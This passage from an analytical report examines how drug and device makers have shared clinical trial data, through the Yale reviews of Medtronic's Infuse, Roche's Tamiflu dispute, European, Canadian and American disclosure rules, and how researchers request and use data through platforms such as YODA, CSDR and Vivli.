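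The reviews gave less support to the critics' claim that Infuse was clearly more dangerous than the alternative. Fu and colleagues found that the overall risk of an adverse event within two years of lower-spine surgery was similarly high with the protein and with a hip graft, at 77 to 93 percent. But they warned that the trials had recorded harms poorly. When Medtronic announced the project, Carragee had already told the Star Tribune that Yale could not repair flaws in the original studies. Outsiders with patient-level data can correct errors in how a trial was reported, but they cannot recover data the trial never collected.

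### What happened to Infuse and its data

Medtronic's *First-of-Its-Kind Independent Review of INFUSE Bone Graft Coordinated by Yale University* (2013) says the reviews' findings add to the evidence that Infuse is "a safe and effective treatment option" in its approved uses. But Krumholz said in Yale Alumni Magazine's *Sunshine in medical research* that the reviews had shown "the actual paucity of data" on whether it was safe and effective. Medtronic had some grounds for its reading, because it had designed the original trials to show that Infuse worked as well as a hip graft, and the reviews broadly agreed that it did. The company also said that it had given the FDA complete figures on adverse events and that the product's label included them; if so, the regulator had information that the journals' readers lacked.

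Infuse stayed on the market, and Medtronic said it was discussing new uses with the FDA. Surgeons have continued to use the protein outside its original approval. *The Role of Recombinant Human Bone Morphogenetic Protein–2 in Atlantoaxial Arthrodesis* (Taman, Teshome and colleagues, 2025) examines its use in upper-neck surgery at one American hospital between 2015 and 2020.

The effect on Medtronic's legal position is harder to judge. Yale's data use agreement barred researchers from using the data for litigation, which removed one risk of sharing it, but anyone could read the published reviews, including lawyers for injured patients. The reviews did not end the accusations against Medtronic. The Star Tribune later reported that the company had failed to report more than 750 adverse events found in a review of patients' charts from 2006 to 2008, according to Medtech Insight's *No Advantage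 For Medtronic’s InFuse Versus Bone Graft In Spine Fusion*. Medtronic replied that the newspaper had left out key facts. If the newspaper was right, those events were probably missing from the FDA reports that the Yale teams used.

*Overview and experience of the YODA Project with clinical trial data sharing* (Ross, Waldstreicher and colleagues, 2018) counts only four requests from outsiders for the data. Yale approved all four, and two led to publications. No requests arrived after January 2014, and Medtronic withdrew the data in summer 2015. The withdrawal weakened one of the project's safeguards. Krumholz had answered doubts about Yale taking Medtronic's money by pointing out that anyone who distrusted the findings could check the data, but new applicants could do so for only about two years.

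### What an intermediary solves

The reanalysis of GSK's Study 329 was open to an obvious objection because two of its authors had ties to lawsuits against the company. A review by GSK's own statisticians would have been at least as easy to dismiss. Yale's arrangement avoided both problems, since neither Medtronic nor its critics picked the analysts. Using two teams also showed readers which conclusions depended on the analysts' choices. For example, York's team found that Infuse improved fusion, but Oregon's did not.

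Firms have reasons of their own to want an intermediary. Kuntz listed Medtronic's worries about open access, including whether the person requesting the data had any "interest in the truth" and was competent to analyze it. An academic body that screens proposals can ease these worries without giving the company a veto.

But the company still chooses and pays the intermediary, as bond issuers do with rating agencies. Yale had less reason than those agencies to favour its client, because its reputation was at stake and other institutions did the analysis. Even so, an intermediary that wants to work with more companies must avoid scaring them off.

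Medtronic also chose the product and the timing. It brought in Yale nine years after Infuse went on sale, when critics had already accused it in print and investigators were at work. By then, refusing scrutiny would have looked like an admission. Medtronic also held all the data, so it could have checked privately how Infuse compared with a hip graft before agreeing to the review. The decision was therefore less risky than it looks, although Medtronic could not control what the teams would say about its publications. The partnership covered only Infuse and ended in 2015. It did not oblige Medtronic to submit any other product, including those that nobody had yet questioned.

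### Johnson & Johnson hands over the decision

In 2014 Johnson & Johnson signed a much broader agreement with Yale. It covered trials of all the company's drugs, including old ones, but excluded early (Phase I) trials. A critic could now ask for data on a drug the company would have preferred to leave alone. In *Give the Data to the People*, Krumholz called the agreement "an extraordinary donation to society", but the company had hired his group to administer it, so he was hardly neutral.

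As Ross and colleagues describe the system, Yale designs the application process, sets the criteria and makes the final decision on each request. Its reviewers, who do not know who is applying or who funds the work, assess whether the proposal has a clear scientific purpose and whether the data can answer the question. Johnson & Johnson, also without knowing the applicant's identity, separately reports whether the data exist, whether it can anonymise them, and whether it has already done a similar analysis. Yale publishes both assessments.

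Hiding the applicant's name makes it difficult for the company to treat critics differently from supporters. GSK, by contrast, knew who was asking for Study 329. Yale had not rejected any requests by November 2019, according to the National Academies' *Data-Sharing Platforms* (2020).

Approved researchers sign a renewable one-year data use agreement with Yale. They may not try to identify participants or use the data for lawsuits or commercial purposes, and they must tell the company about any notable safety finding. They send manuscripts to Yale before publication. If they never publish, Yale posts a summary of their results, so an adverse finding is less likely to go unreported.

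Johnson & Johnson kept some control over what researchers could access. If another company owns part of a product, it must also consent, and trials that ended less than 18 months ago are usually unavailable. Researchers work inside a secure platform that Johnson & Johnson licenses, and cannot download the data without a special exception. Approved researchers had received Medtronic's data as files, so they could use their own software and combine the data with other sources. When Johnson & Johnson added medical devices in 2015, it included only those approved since early 2014. JD Supra's *Medical device clinical trial data* pointed out that this excluded many products then on sale. Johnson & Johnson also pays the costs of the system. A smaller device maker, SI-BONE, joined YODA in 2016 on terms closer to Medtronic's, offering data on a single implant.

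## Roche's refusal over Tamiflu, and the disclosure rules for drug companies

GSK and Medtronic had already suffered most of the damage from criticism when they opened their records. In 2009, by contrast, governments were still stockpiling Tamiflu, an influenza drug made by the Swiss company Roche. For more than three years, Roche withheld most of the trial records that independent researchers requested. The dispute added to the pressure on regulators to release such records themselves.

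### The fight for the Tamiflu reports

Before the H1N1 influenza outbreak of 2009, the United States alone had stockpiled nearly $1.5 billion worth of Tamiflu (oseltamivir). Health authorities in America, Europe and Australia said the drug would prevent complications such as pneumonia. Doshi, Jefferson and Del Mar (2012), in *The Imperative to Share Clinical Study Reports*, traced most of these claims to a 2003 article that pooled ten of Roche's own trials. Only two of the ten had appeared in peer-reviewed journals, according to *Reporting bias in medical research*. The FDA, which knew of the same trials, had concluded that they did not show fewer complications. It required Roche to say so on the label and cited the company for claiming otherwise.

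Doshi and his co-authors were reviewing Tamiflu for Cochrane, an international network that publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. An earlier Cochrane review had relied on the 2003 article, and in 2009 the team asked Roche for the data behind that article. Roche first declined because another group was already working on a similar analysis. It then offered a contract that would have kept both the data and the contract's existence confidential, and the reviewers refused to sign. In December the *BMJ*, a British medical journal, published their doubts about the drug. In response, Roche publicly promised to release "full study reports" for the ten trials within days.

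The reviewers received about 3,200 pages, which contained only parts of the ten reports and did not include the trial protocols. Over the next year and a half, Roche gave several reasons for not releasing more. It cited patient confidentiality and intellectual property, questioned the independence of some reviewers, and complained that they copied journalists into their emails. In April 2011 it told them that examining medicines in such detail was the job of regulators. But the European Medicines Agency (EMA) did not have the full reports for at least 15 Tamiflu trials, apparently because it had never asked for them. This account comes from one side of the dispute, Doshi and colleagues, although they quote Roche's letters at length.

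The team had more success with the EMA. The European Ombudsman had called the agency's repeated refusals to disclose documents "maladministration", and in 2010 the EMA adopted a new policy on requests, according to *Sharing clinical trial data on patient level*. The reviewers applied in January 2011 and four months later had 16 unredacted Tamiflu reports, totalling 25,453 pages, as they recall in *Open data 5 years on*. The FDA, by contrast, treated such reports as commercial secrets and almost never released them.

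The *BMJ* kept campaigning publicly for the rest. It said it would publish trials only if their authors promised to share the relevant data on request, and it reported that 60 percent of Roche's data from late-stage trials had never been published, according to Pharmaceutical Technology. Roche gave way in 2013 and handed over its full reports. By then secrecy benefited the company less, because the EMA had already released many of the documents and GSK had promised to open its own archive.

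### What the full reports showed

The review based on these documents, *Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children* (Jefferson, Jones and colleagues, 2014), used 107 clinical study reports from the EMA, Roche and GSK, the maker of a similar drug, zanamivir. The formal analysis covered 20 trials of Tamiflu with 9,623 participants and 26 of zanamivir with 14,628. The table gives the main results for Tamiflu against placebo in adults, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets.

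| Outcome | Effect of Tamiflu |
|---|---|
| Time until symptoms first eased | 16.8 hours shorter (8.4 to 25.1), or 6.3 days instead of 7 |
| Admission to hospital | No significant effect: a difference of 0.15 percentage points (-0.78 to 0.91) |
| Pneumonia, as reported by patients and not verified | 1.0 point lower (0.22 to 1.49) |
| Nausea | 3.7 points higher (0.9 to 7.4) |
| Vomiting | 4.6 points higher (2.4 to 7.6) |
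| Influenza with symptoms, when taken as a preventive | 3.1 points lower (1.8 to 3.9) |

For every 22 adults treated, one extra person vomited. The drug appeared to reduce pneumonia, but this effect disappeared in the five trials that used a more detailed diagnostic form, and no treatment trial reported pneumonia confirmed by X-ray. Jefferson and colleagues concluded that the trials could not settle whether Tamiflu prevents complications. That is a weaker claim than saying it does not, but governments had bought the drug assuming the question was settled.

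Roche rejected the review's conclusions, and some independent researchers thought the review missed the drug's main use. *Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* reports general agreement that Tamiflu shortens symptoms by up to a day. Researchers sponsored by Roche attribute this to a specific effect on the virus, an explanation the Cochrane team disputes. No randomised trials can be pooled to show what the drug does for severely ill patients. Observational studies consistently suggest that it lowers their risk of death, so the article favours keeping stockpiles for severe cases. Such studies can mislead because doctors decide who gets the drug, and treated patients may differ from untreated ones. But trials in mostly healthy people, few of whom reach hospital, were unlikely to detect an effect on deaths.

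Although the full reports revealed no disaster, they weakened the case for buying a drug that was selling well, which may explain why Roche resisted disclosure for longer than GSK did over Paxil.

### Lawsuits and a voluntary code

In 2013 two other companies, the American firms AbbVie and InterMune, sued to stop the EMA releasing reports on the arthritis drug Humira and the lung drug Esbriet. Employees of rival drug companies had requested the reports, so the suits were meant to keep them from competitors more than from critics. A European court froze the releases, an appeal judge overturned the freeze later that year, and AbbVie dropped its case in 2014 after the agency accepted some redactions.

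In January 2020 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against two later challengers that had pressed on with their cases, a veterinary drug company and PTC Therapeutics, which makes drugs for rare diseases. The court held that the agency need not presume a study report to be confidential, and that a company that wants a passage kept secret must explain specifically how its release would do harm. The trade publication Pink Sheet called the decision a "big win" for the agency.

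Companies have some reason to fear that rivals will seek their documents. The EMA's annual report for 2025 lists 732 requests for documents of all kinds; 45 percent came from the drug industry and 18 percent from universities and research institutes. The agency closed 475 requests that year and refused only 14, ten of them to protect commercial interests. It thus subjects companies to the disadvantage that Verrecchia stressed, the release of proprietary information.

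The EMA also planned to publish reports without waiting for a request. Its director, Guido Rasi, told a workshop in November 2012 that the decision to publish trial data had been made and the agency now had to work out how. In the summer of 2013, the agency released a draft of what became Policy 0070. Weeks later, the American and European drug industry associations, PhRMA and EFPIA, announced their own principles for sharing data. From January 2014, member companies would consider requests from qualified researchers for patient-level data, study reports and protocols. They would also publish a synopsis of the study report for each newly approved medicine.

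The timing was probably not a coincidence. That July *The Guardian* reported a leaked memo in which the two associations planned to mobilise patient groups against the wider release of trial data. EFPIA had objected to the AllTrials campaign a few months earlier. The principles offered researchers more detailed data than the agency was about to publish, but let each company decide who received the data, much as GSK's system already did. If the industry hoped to prevent mandatory publication of study reports, it failed. But it may have helped keep patient-level data out of the rules, as no regulator has since required companies to publish such data.

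At one stage the agency proposed to let researchers read the reports only on a screen, an arrangement much like the "periscope" that slowed the reanalysis of Study 329. It dropped the idea before adopting the policy, and Scrip's *EMA board agrees data disclosure policy* reported that researchers would be able to download and print the documents.

### Four disclosure rules

Four main sets of rules now cover the disclosure of drug companies' trial data. Two require regulators to publish documents they already hold, one requires companies to post results, and one asks authors to state whether they intend to share their data.

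| Rule | What must be released | Who can see it | What can be held back | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMA Policy 0070, for applications from 2015 | Study reports, the company's summaries, protocols and statistical methods | Anyone who registers and accepts the terms of use | Personal data, and commercial secrets if the agency agrees | No fine |
| Health Canada's regulations, 2019 | Study reports and summaries submitted for approval | Anyone, for non-commercial purposes | Personal data and two narrow kinds of commercial secret | No fine |
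| US reporting law, 2007 | Summary results, within a year of the trial's main completion date | Anyone | Results of unapproved products, for a time | Public notice, fines, loss of federal grants |
| Medical journals' rule, 2018 | A statement on whether the authors will share data | Any reader can see the statement; authors choose who gets the data | All the data, if the authors say so | The journal can reject the paper |

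The European agency has one policy for documents that people request and another, Policy 0070, for documents it publishes unprompted, as *Clinical Trial Data Transparency in the EU* explains. Under Policy 0070, it publishes the documents whether or not it approves the drug. The company proposes redactions and must justify any that protect commercial secrets. The agency reviews the proposed redactions with the presumption that clinical data are generally not commercially confidential, according to EMA's *Clinical data publication*. The policy does not cover initial applications that companies filed before 2015, so it excludes Tamiflu's original trials and those of most older medicines.

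Health Canada once treated everything companies submitted as confidential and released trial data only with the company's consent, as *Quality and Quantity of Information in Summary Basis of Decision Documents* describes. Peter Doshi, of the Tamiflu review, helped to change that by asking for trial data on several products, including Tamiflu, and refusing to sign a confidentiality agreement. In 2018 a Canadian federal court ruled that the regulator could not insist on one. Regulations that took effect the next year end the confidentiality of most clinical information once Health Canada has decided on a drug. The exceptions are data that the company did not use to support its application and descriptions of test methods that only the company uses. People can also ask for data from older applications, so the Canadian rule reaches further back than Policy 0070.

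The American law covers far more trials but requires much less information about each one. Sponsors, the companies or institutions responsible for trials, must post summary results on a public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov. The law exempts the earliest drug trials and small feasibility studies of devices. For recent trials, sponsors must also upload the protocol and analysis plan, but they may redact personal details and trade secrets. Sponsors that fail to report can receive a public notice of noncompliance and lose federal grants, according to McDermott's *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data*. The FDA can also impose fines that may exceed $10,000 a day.

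As part of their work on drug assessments, researchers at a German health institute checked whether documents gave complete information on items such as how a trial was randomised and what side effects occurred. Study reports gave complete information on 90 percent of the items, registry entries on 51 percent and journal articles on 46 percent, according to *Access to regulatory data from the European Medicines Agency*. A company can therefore comply fully with the American law and still leave a reviewer without much of the information the Cochrane team needed.

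The journals' rule comes from the same committee of editors that had earlier refused to publish unregistered trials, but it is less demanding. Since July 2018, a trial report must state whether the authors will share their data and, if so, when and with whom. Authors can meet the requirement by stating that they will not share. Some journals require more. *PLoS Medicine*, for example, requires authors to make all the data behind their findings available, according to *Sharing all types of clinical data and harmonizing journal standards*.

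### Which rules companies obey

Companies have little room to disobey Policy 0070, because the agency already has the documents and publishes them itself. Publication started slowly. The first reports appeared in October 2016, and in the first year the agency published 54 sets of documents covering 50 medicines. It then suspended publication. Citeline's *EMA Looks For Efficiencies For Companies* dates the suspension to 2018, and *A 10-year update to the principles for clinical trial data sharing* attributes it to a lack of resources. The agency was also moving from London to Amsterdam because of Brexit. During the suspension, it published only data on Covid-19 products.

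Publication resumed for drugs with new active substances that reached the agency's expert committee from September 2023. In the presentation *Clinical data publication*, Quigley (2024), the official in charge, set out a second step for 2025 that would cover most new applications but exclude generics and other copies of existing drugs. The agency published 5,370 documents in 2025, with about 2.4 million pages. But the restart did not cover medicines assessed during the five-year gap, whose reports went unpublished even if companies had followed the rules. A researcher who wants those reports generally has to request them, and at the end of 2025 the agency had not yet begun to process 421 queued requests.

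The problem for journals is that authors can easily promise to share data, and editors seldom check whether they do. Danchev, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Data Sharing*, examined 487 trial reports published in three leading journals after the new rule came in. Authors declared that they would share data in 69 percent of the reports, including 61 percent of those on industry-funded trials and 89 percent of those on trials funded by the US National Institutes of Health. In 89 articles the authors promised to put patient-level data in a repository, but Danchev and colleagues found only 17 of those datasets there. The other 72 groups of authors had not necessarily broken their word, because about half had said that they would wait for an embargo to end or a product to win approval. But such statements let a company sound open while delaying the release until the commercial risk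 has passed.

Other researchers have tested such promises by asking for the data:

- Savage and Vickers (2009), in *Empirical Study of Data Sharing by Authors Publishing in PLoS Journals*, wrote to ten authors whose journals required them to share. Four refused, three never answered, and reminding the refusers of the rule changed nothing. They obtained one dataset.
- Rowhani-Farid and Barnett (2016), in *Has open data arrived at the British Medical Journal (BMJ)?*, emailed the authors of 38 articles that had offered data. Six sent them.
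- Data could be obtained for 46 percent of randomised trials in a later study of the *BMJ* and *PLoS Medicine*, two journals with strict policies, according to *Data sharing in PLOS ONE*.

The last result suggests that requiring authors to share data works better than asking for a statement about sharing, although more than half the data remained unavailable even under the requirement. The weaker rule may have had no effect in some fields. *Data Sharing and Reanalyses Among Randomized Clinical Trials Published in Surgical Journals* (Bergeat, Lombard and colleagues, 2022) compared 65 surgical trials from before the editors' policy with 65 from after it and found no link between the policy and data sharing. Editors have little power over authors once a paper is published, and authors lose nothing by refusing to share data.

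The American law carries penalties, but for years sponsors had little reason to fear them. In *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre checked all 4,209 trials they could identify as due to report by September 2019. Sponsors had posted results for 64 percent of them, and on time for 41 percent. Goldacre, a leader of AllTrials, was hardly a neutral observer, but the team published its data and code, so anyone can repeat the count.

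After adjusting for features such as the size of the sponsor, companies had about three times the odds of posting results on time that universities and other sponsors outside government had. Trials run by the US government had the worst record, at 31 percent. This is evidence against the view that missing results are mainly due to companies hiding bad news. Large companies have staff whose job is to meet such deadlines, while an academic whose trial has failed gains little from writing it up. Companies also tended to post results just before the deadline. Once a trial was overdue, however, they were less likely than other sponsors ever to report it, and some may well have withheld results deliberately.

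Sponsors comply far more often when a trial supports a drug that the FDA has approved. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* looked at drugs for psychiatric and neurological conditions. Before the law applied, companies had posted results for 10 of 101 trials; afterwards they posted them for all 41. Publication also improved for trials whose results were not positive. Of the 29 earlier ones, 10 went unpublished and 7 were published in a misleading way. All 6 later ones were published, one of them misleadingly. These numbers are small, and other pressures for openness were growing in the same years. Even so, Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that results for drugs approved between 2016 and 2024 took longer to appear, on average, than the one year the law allows.

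A similar pattern appears in the studies that the FDA asks for when it approves a drug. Companies completed them for nearly nine in ten of the drugs concerned and published the vast majority of the results, according to RAPS's *Study*. These companies want the regulator's goodwill, and the regulator knows which study it is waiting for, whereas neither is true of a small trial of an abandoned product.

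It takes effort to work out who has broken the American law on reporting trial results. FDA staff often have to search an individual trial's files to decide whether the law covers it, according to *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities*, an article by TranspariMED, which campaigns for trial reporting. The rules were unclear until new regulations took effect in 2017, and in 2020 a federal court extended the reporting duty to trials from the previous ten years. The two main estimates of the share of missing results still differ. The FDA's was 29.6 percent in 2026, while an independent tracker's was 21.5 percent.

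The FDA has also chosen to be lenient. By April 2026 it had sent 232 preliminary warnings since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021, according to FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*. It has never fined anyone, according to TranspariMED. Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting* reported that when a campaign group petitioned for fines, the FDA agreed to publish its preliminary warnings but refused to impose penalties, citing its discretion.

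In March 2026 the FDA sent messages to more than 2,200 companies and researchers whose trial results seemed to be missing. In October it sent noncompliance letters to two companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*). TranspariMED's founder expects the March messages to bring in hundreds of results, because similar reminders have worked in Europe. Holly Fernandez Lynch of the University of Pennsylvania wants the agency to "just drop the hammer" and start issuing fines.

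Both could be right. A reminder should work on a university that has forgotten a trial or never knew that the law applied to it. It is unlikely to persuade a company that has read its results and prefers to keep them private, because after almost two decades without a fine, the company can reasonably expect not to be fined.

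## How shared trial data is requested, and how little of it was used

The disclosure rules in Europe, Canada and the United States cover study reports and summary results. Researchers who want patient-level data still depend on what companies volunteer, and usually apply through a platform. ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com (CSDR) grew out of GSK's system and serves several companies. Yale's YODA Project mainly handles requests for Johnson & Johnson's trials. Vivli, a non-profit platform that opened in 2018, now lists far more trials than either.

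### One request from start to finish

Suppose a university team wants to know whether an arthritis drug works less well in heavier patients. It first picks suitable trials from Vivli's public list. If a trial is not listed, the team can ask the company about it, and the company answers at its discretion. The team then fills in a form covering its research question, statistical plan, funding and conflicts of interest. One form can include trials from several companies, and each company reviews it separately. Vivli's *How-To* (2026), a guide for applicants, describes these steps and most of the later ones.

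After Vivli checks that the form is complete, the request goes to the companies, and any of them can stop it. Under the 2020 charter of Vivli's review panel, some companies could veto a request "in exceptional circumstances" if they saw a conflict of interest or a competitive risk (Vivli, 2020). Vivli's *Independent Review Panel Charter* (2025) no longer mentions a veto, but some companies may decline any request that does not meet their own data-sharing criteria. That looks like a wider power, because each company writes its own criteria. Vivli still publishes the reason for every rejection.

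The request then goes to the independent panel, if the company has chosen to use it. A chair and three other members, with expertise in fields such as statistics and ethics, have 30 days to judge whether the research makes sense and whether the team can do it. The company cannot overturn their decision. Some companies use a panel only to review requests they have already rejected. According to Pfizer's *Data Requests*, the company sends a panel the requests it has rejected on scientific merit.

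These panels are not wholly separate from the industry, because the companies pay for them. All members of the first panel for GSK's system had declared consulting fees or indirect support from GSK, according to *Are manufacturers sharing data as promised?* (2015). The Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, later took over as the panel's secretariat.

After approval, the team needs a signed data use agreement, which Vivli does not negotiate. The company anonymises the data and uploads them to a secure research environment, a remote workspace from which the team can export results but not patient records. Access lasts a year and can be renewed. If the lead researcher takes a job at a company, or the team changes its statistical plan, the approval process may start again and take another two to five months.

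The team must send any paper to Vivli at least 30 days before submitting it to a journal, and Vivli passes it to the companies. The companies can comment on the science, but the team need not follow their advice. They can also ask the team to remove confidential information, which is a much narrower right than a veto over findings. A team with nothing to publish must write a summary of its results for Vivli to post.

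Cost is a small obstacle for most teams. Applying is free, and Vivli provides a standard workspace free for the first year, then charges $12 a day, or about $4,400 for a full second year. The most powerful machines cost up to $280 a day from the start, which matters for work on medical images or large models. YODA charges researchers nothing, and CSDR usually gives them a free year.

Applicants usually wait months for data. *Clinical trial data sharing* (Kochhar, Knoppers and colleagues, 2019), an account by members of CSDR's review panel, gives a median of 190 days from application to data. For requests made in 2021, CSDR's *Metrics* page gives averages of two months for the initial and company checks, one month for the panel and 1.4 months for the contract. Vivli may be no faster. The data statement in *Werner helicase inhibitor for advanced microsatellite instability solid tumors*, a 2026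 report on a Roche trial, puts approval at two to five months, and the company anonymises the data only after that.

The other platforms differ mainly in who decides on requests and where researchers can work with the data. CSDR requires a qualified statistician on the team, and most of its companies check that the project does not compete with their own publication plans (*Review of Requests*). Researchers cannot appeal a rejection. YODA does not require a statistician, and Yale rather than the company makes the final decision. Project Data Sphere, a platform for cancer trials, lets qualified researchers download data to their own computers. In return, companies give it less data, mostly from trials' control groups, so researchers can study how the disease progresses under standard treatment but cannot check whether the new drug worked.

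| | CSDR | YODA | Vivli | Project Data Sphere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trials listed | 3,072 (April 2024) | Over 500 (2026) | 8,711 (October 2026) | 154 (2021) |
| Who decides | The company checks, then a panel | Yale | The company, then a panel if the company uses one | Open to qualified researchers |
| Where researchers work | Nearly always a secure environment | A secure platform, with rare exceptions | Usually a secure environment | Their own computers |
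| Main limit | Company checks | Recent and jointly owned trials | Each company's own criteria | Mostly control groups |

### How much researchers asked for

Ann Marie Navar and her colleagues at Duke University made an early count of requests to CSDR, YODA and a smaller system run by Bristol Myers Squibb, up to the end of 2015. The three systems offered 3,255 trials. They had received 234 requests and approved 154, and 113 teams had completed agreements. Researchers had asked for only 505 of the trials, or 15.5 percent. *Researchers Find Uses for Open Access Trial Databases* (Proffitt, 2016) reports that review panels had rejected only 12 requests, so rejections do not explain the low use.

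The share of trials requested was higher, at 24.7 percent, for phase III trials, the large late-stage ones on which approval usually depends (Applied Clinical Trials' *Duke Clinical Research Institute Announces Study Published in JAMA* (2016)). Some of the disuse is therefore harmless, because an archive that includes every small early study will contain many that nobody needs. The percentage of trials requested therefore understates the archive's usefulness.

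Three years later, demand at CSDR had hardly grown. Kochhar and colleagues count 70 proposals in 2014 and 97 in 2018, with little change in between. Of the more than 4,000 studies CSDR had ever listed, researchers had requested 1,457, most only once or twice. The panel had approved 291 of 471 proposals, and 222 teams had gained access to data. The panel members were most puzzled by 54 teams that completed the whole process but never logged in.

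By 2021, four platforms (CSDR, YODA, Vivli and the Bristol Myers Squibb system) had listed 1,201 requests on their websites, of which they had approved 586. Ninety-five of the approved projects had led to a paper in a peer-reviewed journal, and 42 more had reported results in another form. Together, these made up less than a quarter of the approved projects, but many had not had time to finish. Vivli, the newest of the multi-company platforms, had papers from four of its 84 approved requests.

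Requests to Vivli have since grown quickly. It had received about 621 between its launch and November 2022, according to Clinical Research News' *Vivli To Expand Due To New Data-Sharing Policy Affecting NIH-Funded Research* (2022), and 2,233 by 1 October 2026, according to its own count. Between those two dates it received more than 400 a year, roughly three times the earlier rate. Some of the growth came from CSDR, where proposals fell to about 55 a year between early 2019 and April 2024 as companies such as Roche left. But CSDR never received more than 97 proposals in a year before 2019, so most of Vivli's growth must have come from elsewhere.

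Vivli reports 1,054 requests approved, 281 denied, 865 withdrawn and 228 in progress, which add up to 195 more than it received. One likely reason is that when a request goes to several companies, one can approve it and another deny it. Vivli also counts more signed agreements (1,099) than approvals, perhaps because researchers sign before the companies decide. Approvals amount to 47 percent of all requests received, counting withdrawn and pending ones as failures, or 79 percent of approvals and denials alone. Vivli also classes a request as withdrawn when the research team has not answered a demand for changes for three months.

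The figure most relevant to Navar's finding is 5,566 "studies accessed", or 64 percent of the studies listed. The true share is lower if Vivli counts a study again each time a new team uses it, so 64 percent is best read as a maximum. The table compares the main counts.

| | Trials listed | Requests | Approved | Share of trials requested | Publications |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three platforms, end of 2015 | 3,255 | 234 | 154 | 15.5% | 1 |
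| CSDR, January 2019 | Over 4,000 at some time | 471 | 291 | Under 37% | At least 41 |
| YODA, April 2024 | 459 | 385 | 368 | 89.5% | 119 |
| Vivli, October 2026 | 8,711 | 2,233 | 1,054 | At most 64% | 646 |

YODA's figures come from Ross (2024), *The Yale Open Data Access (YODA) Project*, a talk by one of the project's leaders. The 89.5 percent is less impressive than it looks because Johnson & Johnson first listed the trials that researchers seemed most likely to want and added others on request, and a list built that way will always show heavy use. The number of papers is harder to inflate, and it has kept rising, to 157 by January 2025 (Clinical Leader's *A Decade Of Data Sharing* (2025)) and more recently to 215, from 166 projects (Yale School of Public Health's *Yale University Open Data Access (YODA)*).

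The 15.5 percent figure, then, no longer describes the field. Researchers now make real use of these archives, although 400 requests a year is still modest for 59 contributors and thousands of trials. The platforms also receive requests more often than BioLINCC, an older public repository run by the US government's heart and lung institute. BioLINCC received 370 requests in its first 17 years, according to *Data sharing in clinical trials*.

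### Few requests to check results

Campaigners had wanted the data opened largely so that outsiders could check what companies had published. By Navar's count, only five of the 113 projects were designed to re-examine a trial's main result. Most teams studied subgroups of patients, predictors of who responds to a drug, or the disease itself. Navar found much of this work exciting and mentioned four projects on how people respond to placebo, a use of the data GSK's scientists had hoped for.

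The later figures show the same pattern, but its size depends on what counts as checking earlier findings. Of the 586 projects approved by 2021, four were classed as attempts to repeat or corroborate earlier findings, one of them at YODA. Yet Ross and colleagues reported that 24 of YODA's first 100 requests for Johnson & Johnson data included validating earlier research as a purpose. Applicants could give several purposes, so a team might plan to reproduce the published result as a first step towards something else, and that check could still expose an error. The 24 requests are therefore probably the better guide to how often researchers test a company's results, and the four projects to how often such testing is the main aim.

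Navar thought that scientists "aren't as interested in repeating someone else's work". Journals are partly responsible, and she urged them to publish reanalyses whether or not they confirmed the original. Otherwise, a researcher who spends a year confirming a company's paper may have little to show for it.

### Why requests come to nothing

Of the 757 proposals in CSDR's metrics to April 2024, 374 got as far as having the data ready, and 129 led to a publication. Before the data were ready, researchers withdrew or stopped replying 218 times, while the companies and the panel turned down proposals or told applicants to resubmit 117 times. At Vivli, withdrawals outnumber denials by about three to one. More projects therefore fail because researchers give up than because they are refused, though a tiresome process can make people give up.

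Delay is one obvious cause of the low use. In *Opening clinical trial data*, researchers who had made four requests through CSDR called the process "time consuming and demotivating". A six-month wait uses up much of a short fellowship, which may explain why some teams never logged in. Delay cannot explain everything, because Vivli's requests tripled with no sign that its approvals had become much faster.

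Remote-only analysis is a nuisance for researchers. Users of YODA's early platform reported that the software was hard to learn and sometimes closed without warning, losing their work. They also had trouble combining Johnson & Johnson's data with data from elsewhere, which many meta-analyses require. Three of the eight requests that had ended early by 2018 did so because the researchers could not download the data. But Medtronic's Infuse data could be downloaded and still drew only four requests. This is weak evidence, since two expert groups had just examined the product, but it suggests that being able to download data matters only when researchers already have a reason to want it.

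Lack of money and time seems to matter more. In Navar's sample, 68 percent of the projects had no direct funding. Of the 82 teams that had gained access to Johnson & Johnson's data by August 2018, 19 had abandoned their projects because they had other commitments or lacked the statistical skill to work on the platform. Ross later said that many early users had treated the data as an "extra" project. YODA responded by reviewing each project every year and requiring a report of the results. Its output has grown since, but YODA also changed its platform and older projects had more time to finish, so it is unclear how much the firmer rules helped.

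Academic credit also gives researchers a reason to put other work ahead of reanalysing shared data. Taherifard, Hakimian and colleagues, in *Metrics of Primary and Secondary Publications of Clinical Trials With Data Shared*, followed 294 Johnson & Johnson trials and found 1,699 later papers that used the trials' patient-level data. The original investigators wrote 69 percent of them. Their papers received a median of 5.8 citations a year, compared with 3.2 for papers by outsiders. The difference may partly reflect the original investigators' fame or their earlier choice of the best questions. Either way, someone building a career would usually do better to run or join a trial than to reanalyse one.

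The Duke researchers also suspected that many scientists did not know the platforms existed. Eric Peterson, who headed their institute, called the low use "a failure to get the word out". That was plausible in 2016, and Vivli's growth is consistent with it. But the growth is also consistent with the simpler explanation that Vivli has more trials from more companies in one place, and the evidence does not show which explanation is correct.

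### Trials that researchers cannot get

Usage figures cover only the trials that companies have agreed to list. To find out how many trials are left out, Hopkins, Modi and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneity and Utility of Pharmaceutical Company Sharing of Individual-Participant Data Packages*, began with 203 trials that had supported American approvals of cancer drugs over the previous decade. Companies considered 91 of them eligible for sharing. The team asked 16 companies for all 91, to study how benefits and side effects differ by race and sex. The median wait was 123 days, and after a year the team had data from 70 trials, about a third of the original 203.

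For the 21 eligible trials that the team did not get, companies cited:

- concerns about the planned statistics (7 trials)
- overlap with information already public (4)
- continuing work with regulators (4)
- shared or sold ownership of the drug (4)
- no reason (2)

The first two reasons, which account for 11 trials, are the kind of scientific judgments independent panels exist to make, but in each case the company decided by itself.

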